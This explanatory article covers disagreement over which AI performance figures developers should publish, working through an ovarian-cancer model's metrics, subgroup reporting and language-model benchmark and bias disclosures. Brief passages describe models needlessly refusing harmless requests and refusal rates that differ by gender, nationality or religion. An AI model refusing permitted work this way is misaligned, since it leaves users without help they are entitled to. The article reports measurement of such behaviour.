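# Why experts disagree about which performance numbers AI developers should disclose

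## What performance numbers measure and where developers publish them

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems test their models before release and publish some of the results. A model is a program that has learned from data to produce an output, such as the probability that a tumour is cancerous or an answer to a typed question. Most published results are numbers, such as the share of cancers a model detects or the share of programming problems it solves. What developers publish varies a good deal between companies and between fields, and researchers, doctors, regulators and the companies themselves disagree about what they should publish.

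Experts disagree partly about values and partly about arithmetic. Two figures from the same test can give opposite impressions of the same model, and a figure that answers a hospital's question may be of no use to a patient. Readers can calculate most of the common measures by hand from one small table.

### The documents

A model card is a short public document that states what a model is for and how well it performed in tests. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format: one or two pages on who built the model, which uses the developer intended and ruled out, what data the testers used, which measures they chose and why, and the results.

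Companies that build the leading language models (the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude) publish a much longer report, called a system card, when they release a model. It covers capability tests, safety tests and safeguards, which are measures to stop the model from helping with dangerous tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model that the company released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the next card section by section, with headings that include biological threats, cyber, harmlessness, and the model's safety when it acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools.

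System cards also change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and six days later revised the section on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Among other changes, it clarified which tests it had constructed after training the model. Anyone who quotes a system card therefore needs to note the version's date.

Most people probably see performance numbers in a launch post, the web page announcing a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has separate sections on performance and safety, and also lists prices. Launch posts condense results heavily. In its June 2026 post for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic took only a couple of sentences to report that its alignment test found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of an earlier model, and referred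 readers to the system card for details.

For medical AI, regulators publish summaries of the evidence behind devices they have allowed onto the market. The US Food and Drug Administration posts them for many of the devices it clears. Journal papers give more detail on method, but they can still leave out information they should report. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 studies of one cancer model and found that they reported, on average, 61% of the items on TRIPOD, a checklist of what such studies should report.

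Reporting practices are looser outside medicine. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) read 200 papers from leading conferences on computer vision and language processing and found that most gave single figures with no indication of their uncertainty. They suggest this is because researchers usually want to know whether one training method beats another, and a single figure on a standard test is often enough for that. The papers may not tell someone who wants to use a particular model in a particular setting how well it would work there.

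### The readers

Mitchell and colleagues list several groups that might read a model card. Organisations decide whether to buy or adopt a model, and software developers decide whether to build a product on it. Policymakers want to know how it might fail in ways that affect the public, and regulators in some fields must decide whether a company may sell it. Other researchers compare it with their own models. People who never chose the model but are affected by its output may use the card to seek a remedy when something goes wrong.

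*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool. The first is which decision the tool changes. Others include whether anyone studied patients like the clinician's own and who is harmed when the model is wrong.

Different readers need different performance numbers. If a model flags a woman as a likely cancer case, she wants to know how often such flags are right. A hospital manager wants to know how many women the model will flag in a month, and a regulator may care most about the cancers it misses.

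### One table of results

ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors can use it to choose between a conservative operation and an advanced one, or to decide whom to refer to a cancer centre. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) used it as their worked example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Their data came from 894 women awaiting surgery, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour and 460 a benign one.

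ADNEX gives each woman a probability. To turn that into a decision, somebody has to set a decision threshold, the score at or above which the output counts as a "yes". A common recommendation for ADNEX is 10%. The results at that threshold were as follows.

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (10% or more) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
| Not flagged (under 10%) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
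| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, which is 414 out of 434 in the malignant column, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the model leaves unflagged, here 296 out of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value (PPV), calculated from the top row, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 414 out of 578, or 72%. Accuracy is the share of all cases the model gets right, here 414 plus 296 out of 894, or 79%.

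All four figures come from the same model, tested on the same women at the same threshold. A developer trying to sell the model might quote the 95%, while a critic might point out that it flagged 36% of the women with benign tumours for advanced surgery, and both figures would be accurate.

Accuracy counts every error equally, even though some do more harm than others. For example, 20 missed cancers and 164 false alarms count as 184 errors. Hutchinson and colleagues noticed that most of the measures they often saw in research papers also don't distinguish between types of error. Net benefit is one attempt to account for the difference. It subtracts false positives from true positives after weighting them by their relative harm.

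Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the model flags, while PPV is the share of flagged women who have cancer. On the day of the scan, clinicians know which women the model has flagged but not which women have cancer. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues consider PPV more clinically relevant, although it also has a drawback.

### Why the share of true cases matters

Almost half of the 894 women had cancer. The proportion was so high because all of them had already reached the point of surgery. Suppose a hospital used ADNEX much earlier, on 10,000 women of whom only 5% have cancer, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

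Of the 500 women with cancer, the model would flag 477. Of the 9,500 without, it would flag 3,387. So 3,864 women would get a flag, and 477 of them would have cancer, which is a PPV of 12%. Seven out of eight flags would be false alarms, and yet the model would be the same model, with the same threshold. In general, writing prevalence for the share of people who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

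Accuracy gives an even odder result. In this imaginary hospital, ADNEX would be right about 66% of the time, while a model that never flagged anybody would be right 95% of the time but find no cancers. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (2026), another guide for clinicians, warns against using overall accuracy to judge screening for rare conditions for this reason.

Two British studies evaluated the ADNEX model in real patients. Sundar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic tests for ovarian cancer in premenopausal women with non-specific symptoms (ROCkeTS)*, tested it on women referred to hospital with symptoms and an abnormal blood test or scan. Do, Crisp and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of the implementation of IOTA-ADNEX ultrasound triage*, followed women through two suspected ovarian cancer clinics that had adopted the model. All figures below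 use the 10% threshold.

| Study | Women tested | Share with the condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Calster and colleagues | 894 | 49% | 95% | 64% | 72% |
| Sundar and colleagues | 617 | 7% | 89% | 75% | 22% |
| Do and colleagues | 306 | 4% | 92% | 89% | 27% |

PPV fell sharply, as the formula predicts, but not as far as it would have if sensitivity and specificity had kept their original values. In that case, the formula gives about 18% for the second study and 11% for the third. The difference comes mostly from specificity, which was higher in both studies. This is probably because, at least in the clinics, many of the women were easy to clear. The scan found normal ovaries or no obvious mass in 132 of the 306, whereas every woman in the original test had a tumour. Sensitivity and specificity vary less than PPV, but they also depend on which patients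 are tested, though textbooks often treat them as fixed properties of a test.

These numbers also depend on the definition of a "case". Sundar and colleagues counted only invasive cancers that began in the ovary or nearby tissue. When they widened the definition to any cancer, including borderline tumours, ADNEX's sensitivity dropped from 89% to 75%. In the clinics, nine of the 13 cases were borderline tumours, and staff had assessed a few women with a simpler set of rules instead of ADNEX. The rows of the table are therefore only roughly comparable.

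The results also depend on the threshold. When Sundar and colleagues tried a lower threshold of 3%, the number of cancers detected rose from 41 to 43 out of 46, and the number of false alarms rose from 142 to 311.

### Ranking, calibration and chance

Some measures don't depend on the threshold. The best known is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman with cancer than to a randomly chosen woman without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. ADNEX got 0.91 in the test of 894 women.

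AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that every ADNEX probability is divided by 100. The order would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. But no woman would score above 1%, so nobody would reach the 10% threshold, and even women with the most obvious cancers would not get advanced surgery.

The thought experiment destroys calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the cases to which it gives a 20% probability turn out to be true. The crudest check compares the sum of the probabilities with the number of cases that occurred. ADNEX's probabilities added up to roughly 353 cancers, but there were 434, or 23% more. The model ranked these women well but, on average, underestimated their risk. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (2026), a review of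 evidence for heart devices, describes this combination of high discrimination (good ranking) and poor calibration as a recurring theme in medical AI.

Finally, the figures depend partly on chance, because a different 894 women would have produced slightly different ones. A 95% confidence interval is a range around a result, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. The interval for ADNEX's sensitivity was 93% to 97%. Van Calster and colleagues calculated their intervals by drawing 1,000 new samples at random from the original group, allowing the same woman to appear more than once in a sample, and measuring how much the results varied.

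Small studies have wide confidence intervals. Do and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 92%, based on 13 cases, of which the model caught 12. The interval runs from 67% to 99%, so these data alone cannot rule out that the model misses almost a third of tumours.

A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in sampling. The original interval for specificity was 60% to 69%, but the two later studies found 75% and 89%. The results differed because the patients were different, not because anyone had miscalculated the interval.

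### How a language model's score differs

Language models do too many things for one table to cover their performance. Developers test them mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

A benchmark score is an accuracy figure in a narrow sense, but it supports a weaker conclusion than ADNEX's error rate does. The 894 women were the kind of patient ADNEX is for, so its error rate among them is a fair guess at its error rate among similar patients. Benchmark writers choose tasks because they are hard, interesting or easy to mark, so the tasks are not a random sample of anything in particular. A model that scores 80% on a set of programming problems might complete far more or far less than 80% of a company's programming work. The score is more useful for comparing two models on the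 same problems.

Scores are comparable only when the test conditions match. A language model can spend more or less computation on a question before answering, and testers can allow it several attempts or give it tools such as a web browser. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected a detail about Vending-Bench, a benchmark in which the model runs a simulated vending machine business. The card listed Fable 5's best result under the "max" effort setting, but the model had achieved it at "high". Another tester could not repeat the result without the correct setting.

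### Capability scores and safety scores

A capability score measures what a model can do, such as solve mathematics problems, write working code, or run a vending machine. A safety score measures something related to harm, such as how often the model misbehaves, how well it resists attempts to misuse it, or whether it has a dangerous ability.

Safety scores often come in pairs, much like sensitivity and specificity. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported how safely the model handles harmful requests and how often it needlessly refuses harmless ones, and found that it did better on both than an earlier model. Either result would mean little alone, since a model could avoid helping with any harmful request by refusing every request, including the harmless ones.

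The line between the two kinds of score is blurry for dangerous abilities, because a higher score can be a selling point in one document and a sign of risk in another. Skill at finding software flaws, for example, helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to break in. In Anthropic's November launch post, the cybersecurity section comes between the sections on coding and science, well before the one on safety. Anthropic's September system card lists cybersecurity among the high-risk areas in which safeguards restrict what Fable will do.

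Safety failures also tend to be rare, which makes them hard to count. If a model behaves well in all of 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, even if the trials resemble real use. When OpenAI revised its card for GPT-6 Astra, it added a similar caution that seeing no failures in the tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

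### Five views on what to publish

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to report results separately for each relevant group of people, because a single figure for the whole test set can hide poor performance for one group. Van Calster and colleagues, writing about medicine, want calibration and net benefit reported alongside AUROC, because doctors act on the model's probabilities and patients bear the consequences. Critics of benchmark reporting want complete results under comparable conditions, so that developers cannot run many tests and publish only the flattering results. Others, concerned mainly with language models, want safety results reported as fully as capability results. Some think developers should have to disclose less than any of these proposals would require, because disclosure carries burdens and risks.

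## The case for reporting results for each group of people

Suppose a test set contains 100 people, 90 from one group and 10 from another. A model gets everyone in the first group right and everyone in the second group wrong, so its accuracy is 90%. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, use this example to show how much an aggregate result (one figure for a whole test set) can hide. A subgroup result, which is the same measure calculated for one group alone, would be 0% for the smaller group.

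Mitchell and colleagues built their model card proposal around results for each group of people. People had usually discovered a model's failures on particular groups only after it was in use, because it had failed them personally. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to look for these failures before release and publish what they found, for single groups such as women and for combinations such as older women, with confidence intervals where possible.

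Advocates of reporting results for each group had precedents from other fields. Crash testers began using dummies with typical female proportions only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drug trials that enrolled only men led to overdoses in women. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered companies to break down clinical trial results by age, race and gender.

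The argument for reporting results for combinations of groups, such as Black women, comes from a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired plenty of women and Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factories, so hiring figures broken down only by sex or only by race would have looked fine.

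### Gender Shades

The proposal also grew out of *Gender Shades* (2018), a study of face analysis. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and Timnit Gebru, who also co-wrote the model card paper, then tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph.

In two existing test sets, women with darker skin made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images, so a program could have misclassified all of them and still scored above 92%. Buolamwini and Gebru instead collected portraits from the websites of six parliaments with a reasonable balance of men and women, three in Africa (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three in northern Europe (Iceland, Finland and Sweden).

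The programs' highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. As Barocas and colleagues point out, the programs had a higher error rate for darker-skinned women than for women or darker-skinned people overall, so a breakdown by gender or skin tone alone would have understated the problem.

Official portraits have similar lighting and poses, which rules out both as explanations for the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru did not account for age, hairstyle, glasses or facial expression, so the study established the gap but not its cause. The study still had consequences. Later research found that the three companies had reduced the disparities. One stopped developing face analysis, and another said it would not sell face recognition to American police. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published aggregate results for face recognition for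 decades, and in 2019 it released its first breakdown by race, sex, age and country of birth.

### The smile detector card

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards to show how the format would work. The first describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. They tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures, and reported four error rates for each group: men, women, younger people, older people, and each combination of gender and age.

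| Error rate | Definition |
|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of people not smiling whom the model labels as smiling |
| False negative rate | Share of smiling people whom the model labels as not smiling |
| False discovery rate | Share of "smiling" labels that are wrong |
| False omission rate | Share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong |

The first three are the complements of specificity, sensitivity and positive predictive value. Mitchell and colleagues wanted all four because different people care about different errors. The operator of a surveillance system wants few false negatives, while the people under surveillance want few false positives.

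At the chosen threshold, the overall rates for all four types of error were between 4% and 14%, which gives little cause for alarm. But the results for each group showed that the false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for anyone else, so when the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong unusually often. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed more of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might suit an app that picks out fun moments from a photo album, but might not suit a very mixed group of people. They suggested training it further on pictures of older men.

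Like positive predictive value, the false discovery rate depends on how common true cases are. If older men in CelebA seldom smile, their false discovery rate would be higher even if the model detected smiles equally well in every group. This is a good reason to publish the four rates together.

The card also shows how the available data limit such a breakdown. The people who labelled CelebA judged gender and age by appearance, with two options for each, and did not record skin type. The card's results therefore could not show whether the model had the gap that Buolamwini and Gebru had found. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to disclose such limits by listing the factors likely to affect performance and the ones they tested, and explaining any difference. These factors include groups of people, equipment such as the type of camera, and surroundings such as the lighting.

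### The toxicity card and its flawed measure

The second card covers Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment roughly as one rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. The groups are the people a comment mentions, regardless of who wrote it. The testers used artificial sentences that were identical except for an identity term such as "gay", "Mexican" or "elderly".

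The first version of the model did badly on sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", as some users had noticed. Jigsaw had largely fixed this by the fifth version. Mitchell and colleagues thought that developers who routinely published model cards might catch such problems earlier.

Their measure was pinned AUC, a variant of AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so calculating it just for comments that mention gay people would miss a bias that raised all those comments' scores equally. Pinned AUC therefore mixes these comments with an equal number drawn from the whole test set. The bias may then place harmless comments about gay people above toxic comments about other subjects, which lowers the pinned AUC.

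A year later, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), who had invented the measure, warned about it in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*. The paper showed that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four comparisons, and that the weights depend on how many comments of each kind the test set contains. To demonstrate this, they started with a test set in which half the comments for every identity term were toxic. They then randomly deleted half of the harmless comments containing "gay", so that about two thirds of the remaining comments containing the word were toxic. The weights, calculated from their formula, change as follows.

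| Harmless comment from | Toxic comment from | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | Whole test set | 25% | 26% |
| "Gay" comments | "Gay" comments | 25% | 23% |
| Whole test set | "Gay" comments | 25% | 34% |
| "Gay" comments | Whole test set | 25% | 17% |

The bias lowers the AUC in the bottom row's comparison, and that comparison loses almost a third of its weight. The row above it gains weight, and it is the easiest comparison for a model that scores comments about gay people too high. So the first version's pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model hadn't changed.

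The toxicity card avoided this problem because its artificial test set was balanced. Real data seldom is, and it often contains few harmless comments with the word "gay", so a developer who applied the card's method to real comments could have published a subgroup result that hid part of the bias. Borkan and colleagues recommended reporting separate comparisons that do not depend on the balance of the data.

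### How often developers publish subgroup results

Researchers have counted subgroup reporting most carefully in medicine. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviews 545 studies of 252 radiology products on the market. Most (392) gave some breakdown of their patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 of the 545 (14%) reported both how well the product worked for at least one of these groups and how many patients were in it. Eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not clearly more likely to report subgroup results than older ones, and sponsorship by the manufacturer made no detectable difference.

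Walston and colleagues also calculated how bad an unreported result could be. If *x* is a group's share of the patients, the lowest possible sensitivity for that group is:

minimum = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ *x*

One chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84% across its studies, and 47% of the patients were women. If women also made up 47% of the true cases, and every missed case was a woman's, sensitivity for women would be 66%. A group that makes up 14% of both patients and true cases could have a sensitivity of zero whenever overall sensitivity is 85% or less. These worst cases are probably far from the truth, but the published figures don't rule them out.

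The FDA's public records contain even less. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for registered trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the agency had authorised by December 2025, and found trials for 34. Nine of these trials reported any subgroup analysis, three by race or ethnicity and none by language.

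Other reviews report higher percentages, partly because they count information that is easier to provide. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found information on sex subgroups for 29% of the 505 devices with a clinical study, and on age subgroups for 23%. That information may describe only who took part, not how well the device worked for them.

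Reporting of participants' demographics seems to have improved. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 95.5% of the summaries for devices cleared through 2023 gave no demographic information. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found that 43.5% of the summaries for devices authorised in 2024 included data on patients' sex, and 15.5% included data on race or ethnicity.

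*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) found a similar gap in Japan, where none of 20 approved products came with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three came with results by scanner brand, the sort of equipment factor that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. One program for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on one manufacturer's machines and 69% on another's.

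Researchers who look for differences in AI performance between groups of patients sometimes find them. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (2026) reviews 27 American studies, several of which found lower sensitivity or more missed diagnoses among minority patients. The evidence is weaker than that total suggests, because some of the studies did not compare a model's accuracy between groups.

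### What the FDA asks for

Windecker and colleagues report that 97% of AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, under which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance indicates that a device performs adequately for its intended use, but Walston and colleagues note that it does not establish that the device is safe and unbiased for particular groups.

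The FDA's most relevant advice is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft on what companies should submit. In the introduction, which Innolitics has reprinted, the agency encourages companies to collect evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups. One appendix contains an example model card, and another shows how to include one in the public summary of a 510(k) clearance.

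The FDA's draft guidance recommends that companies write a statistical plan that covers subgroups before analysing their results, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, *AI may make your device more efficient*. It also recommends testing a device on data from hospitals or clinics that did not supply the training data. The label should describe the test data, the performance measures and the device's known limitations, according to the law firm Orrick's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

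These are recommendations, and the draft is marked as not for implementation. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but in October 2026 it moved the guidance to its top-priority list for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). That list also includes plans to draft guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images. The agency had asked for public comments on regulating devices that use generative AI only that August, in a discussion paper (announced in FDA, 2026).

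### What counts as a group for a language model

ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, gives one probability for one patient, so it is clear which group each result belongs to. With a language model, "group" has at least two meanings. It can refer to the model's users, who write in different languages and dialects, or to the people those users describe. For example, an employer might ask for a summary of a job application from someone whose name suggests a religion or nationality.

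Barocas and colleagues describe a test in which five commercial speech recognition systems made many more errors when transcribing Black speakers than white speakers. The researchers asked both groups to say the same words, so they could be fairly sure that the difference came from the sound of the speech and not the choice of words.

Measuring a gap between groups of people mentioned in prompts is harder, because the result depends on how the tester words the request. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, showed this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They gave it four kinds of writing task about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, and collected 3,200 answers. For each task, they counted how often the answers contained stereotyped keywords and recorded the rate for the worst-affected group.

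| Task | Stereotype rate for the worst-affected group |
|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continue a story | 23% |
| List points about a workplace incident | 13% |
| Write a memo for the personnel department | 4% |

An auditor using a 5% threshold would have flagged all four groups in the story task and none in the memo task. The groups' averages across the four tasks were nearly the same. The experiment detected stereotypes by counting keywords, which is a crude method, and it used a small, older model that may behave differently from current ones. Still, it makes it hard to accept any single figure for a language model's bias without knowing which prompts produced it.

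Some users also get less help if a model refuses requests that mention one nationality more often than requests that mention another. Many testers discard refusals as missing data, so a developer could reduce the stereotypes in its published results by making the model refuse more. There were almost no refusals in the Qwen test, but Vladimirova and colleagues cite other research in which refusal rates differed by gender, nationality, religion and sexual orientation.

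They found little in existing documents that would let a reader check such things. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 mentions a standard bias benchmark, for instance, while DeepSeek's report on its version 3 model contains little or no discussion of bias. They propose that developers add a "Fairness Card" to any generative system that they release, or for which they claim improved fairness. At a minimum, the developer would have to state:

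- the model's version, and how the product that people use differs from the bare model;
- its intended users and uses;
- which harms the tests cover, and from whose point of view;
- which groups and combinations of groups the developer tested, and how it decided who or what belonged to each;
- the prompts, rephrasings, settings and number of answers, and what the testers did with refusals;
- the measures, the scoring method and the thresholds for passing;
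- what the developer did to reduce bias, and what this cost in other respects;
- how it will monitor the system after release.

Researchers testing a particular model could complete a shorter version. Companies would have to cover the whole product, including its safety filters.

Some critics would see the card as a box-ticking exercise that makes disputed categories look more objective than they are. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that it standardises what developers disclose but leaves the definition of fairness open, so readers can at least see what they disagree about. They concede that a developer could still choose prompts that produce flattering results. That is a serious weakness, although outsiders could rerun the test with their own prompts if the developer had published the original ones.

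### Missing labels, privacy and the choice of groups

Calculating a result for a group requires knowing who belongs to it, and the records often don't show this. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (2026) found that 58.6% of AI studies in leading ophthalmology journals from 2020 to 2023 reported patients' sex or gender, and 35.8% reported their race, ethnicity or ancestry.

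Testers can guess which group someone belongs to from a name or photograph, but Barocas and colleagues warn that they will make mistakes and impose identities on people who might reject them. Recording something visible, such as skin tone or glasses, is safer, but a gap by skin tone does not translate directly into a gap by race. The most reliable method is to recruit people, ask them how they identify and pay them for their time. This is slow and expensive, and it puts much of the burden on the disadvantaged groups the test should help.

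Labels also create a privacy problem, because someone could use a file that records people's faces alongside their race or gender to harm them. The politicians in *Gender Shades* had not agreed to take part. An Illinois law on biometric data has led to many lawsuits over the use of residents' faces. Buolamwini and Gebru shared their photographs only with non-commercial researchers. This reduced the risk of misuse, but companies that wanted to check their own products had to assemble a similar collection themselves.

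Testers can protect people's privacy and still report results for each group. Mitchell and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any individual. Vladimirova and colleagues would let developers withhold results for very small groups if they explain what this leaves out. Both methods work worst for rare groups, whose results an average hides most easily.

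The choice of groups is harder to settle. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups produce 40 combinations, many with too few people for a reliable result, so somebody has to leave most of them out. Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers choose groups based on the model's intended use and explain their choices. But a developer who has already seen the results can pick groups with no gap in performance between them. Naming the groups in advance, as the FDA recommends, would make this harder, provided that companies publish the plan.

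Outsiders might choose the groups more impartially than the developer. Barocas and colleagues think that outsiders' results may be taken more seriously, and that outsiders may notice problems the developer has overlooked. But they usually have less money and can see only a system's inputs and outputs. The people in the groups may disagree with both the developer and the outsiders. Some regard face recognition as a threat however well it works, and might prefer that nobody collected their pictures to improve it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card is only as trustworthy as whoever writes it, and also recommend independent audits and consultation with users.

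## The case for reporting calibration and the value of decisions

If a developer publishes only a model's AUROC for each sex and age group, doctors still won't know whether a stated risk of 20% is accurate for any group, or whether patients do better when doctors follow the model. Medical statisticians led by Ben Van Calster of KU Leuven, a Belgian university, want evaluations of medical models to address both questions.

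Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures for models that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They call four items essential:

- AUROC, for how well the model ranks patients;
- a calibration plot, for whether its probabilities are right;
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, for whether it improves decisions;
- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the condition.

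The journal article *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* judges each measure by two criteria. The measure should be "proper", which means that a model with wrong probabilities cannot, on average, score better than a model with correct ones. It should also describe either statistical performance or the value of decisions, not a mixture of both. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and F1, a popular score in machine learning, meets neither. The preprint gives the same tally and makes the same four recommendations.

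### Checking the probabilities

To draw a calibration plot, a tester sorts patients by predicted risk and divides them into, say, ten equal groups. For each group, the tester plots the share who had the condition against the average predicted risk. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues prefer to add a smooth curve fitted to individual patients, because the choice of groups affects how the plot looks.

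ADNEX had predicted too few cancers overall, and its calibration curve ran above the diagonal almost everywhere, so the model had underestimated the risk for women at high and low risk alike. The total alone could not have shown this, because a model can predict the right number of cancers while overestimating the risk for some patients and underestimating it for others.

Some miscalibration is normal when testing a model on new patients. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) warn that miscalibration tends to grow as the new patients, or the ways doctors measure and define things, differ more from those in the original data. They also point out that a miscalibrated model can still be useful, as ADNEX was.

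In the plot of predicted risks, most women with benign tumours had very low probabilities, while the probabilities for women with malignant tumours varied more and were mostly moderate to high. Readers can use such a plot to see how many patients fall near the threshold, where a small error in the probability would change the decision.

### Net benefit, worked through

Net benefit takes its weight for false positives from the decision threshold, *t*. With *N* people tested, the formula is:

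net benefit = (true positives ÷ *N*) − (false positives ÷ *N*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

A surgeon who chooses advanced surgery whenever the risk of cancer is at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations to treat one cancer correctly. A false positive therefore counts one-ninth as much as a true positive (0.1 ÷ 0.9). The table compares using ADNEX to choose each woman's operation with giving every woman the same operation.

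| Policy | Calculation | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Follow ADNEX | 414/894 − (164/894) ÷ 9 | 0.443 |
| Advanced surgery for everyone | 434/894 − (460/894) ÷ 9 | 0.428 |
| Conservative surgery for everyone | 0 − 0 | 0 |

Using the ADNEX model to decide which women get advanced surgery has a net benefit 0.014 higher than giving all of them advanced surgery. This gain is equivalent to giving 1.4 more women per 100 the right operation for their cancer with no extra false alarms, or to sparing 13 women per 100 an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any cancers.

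Per 100 women, ADNEX actually spared 33 with benign tumours an advanced operation and missed about two cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary advanced operations, the misses offset 20 of the 33, leaving a net saving of 13 operations. That gain is modest for a model with an AUROC of 0.91, because almost half of these women had cancer and advanced surgery for everyone was already a fairly good policy.

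The formula implies that a model beats both default policies if the flagged patients' risk is above the threshold and the unflagged patients' risk is below it. ADNEX does so at a 10% threshold, since cancer was present in 72% of the women it flagged and 6% of those it did not. It would also do so in the imaginary hospital where only 5% of women have cancer, because its positive predictive value (PPV) there, 12%, is still above 10%.

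Van Calster and colleagues recommend a decision curve, which plots net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, because doctors and patients weigh the harms differently. Clinicians from several countries gave them a range of 5% to 40% for ADNEX, and the model beat both defaults across that range.

Net benefit also has limits. Testers usually calculate it from past records, assuming that doctors would do what the model suggests and that the outcomes would otherwise have been the same. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show that a model can have good discrimination or calibration after doctors start using it and still harm patients, through a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, if a model predicts that certain patients will do badly and doctors therefore withhold treatment, those patients may do badly as a result, making the model look accurate. Only a study of what happens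 to patients when doctors use the model can rule out such harm.

### Why accuracy and F1 reward wrong probabilities

F1 combines PPV, which machine learning researchers call precision, with sensitivity, which they call recall:

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

An invented example shows how accuracy and F1 fail the test of properness. In it, 100 patients each have a 60% risk of a disease, another 100 each have a 15% risk, and doctors treat anyone whose risk is 10% or more. A model with the correct probabilities flags all 200 patients, 75 of whom have the disease. A second model wrongly gives the lower-risk patients a probability of 5%, so it flags only the first 100 and misses 15 cases.

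| Measure | Correct model (60% and 15%) | Wrong model (60% and 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.5% | 72.5% |
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.74 |
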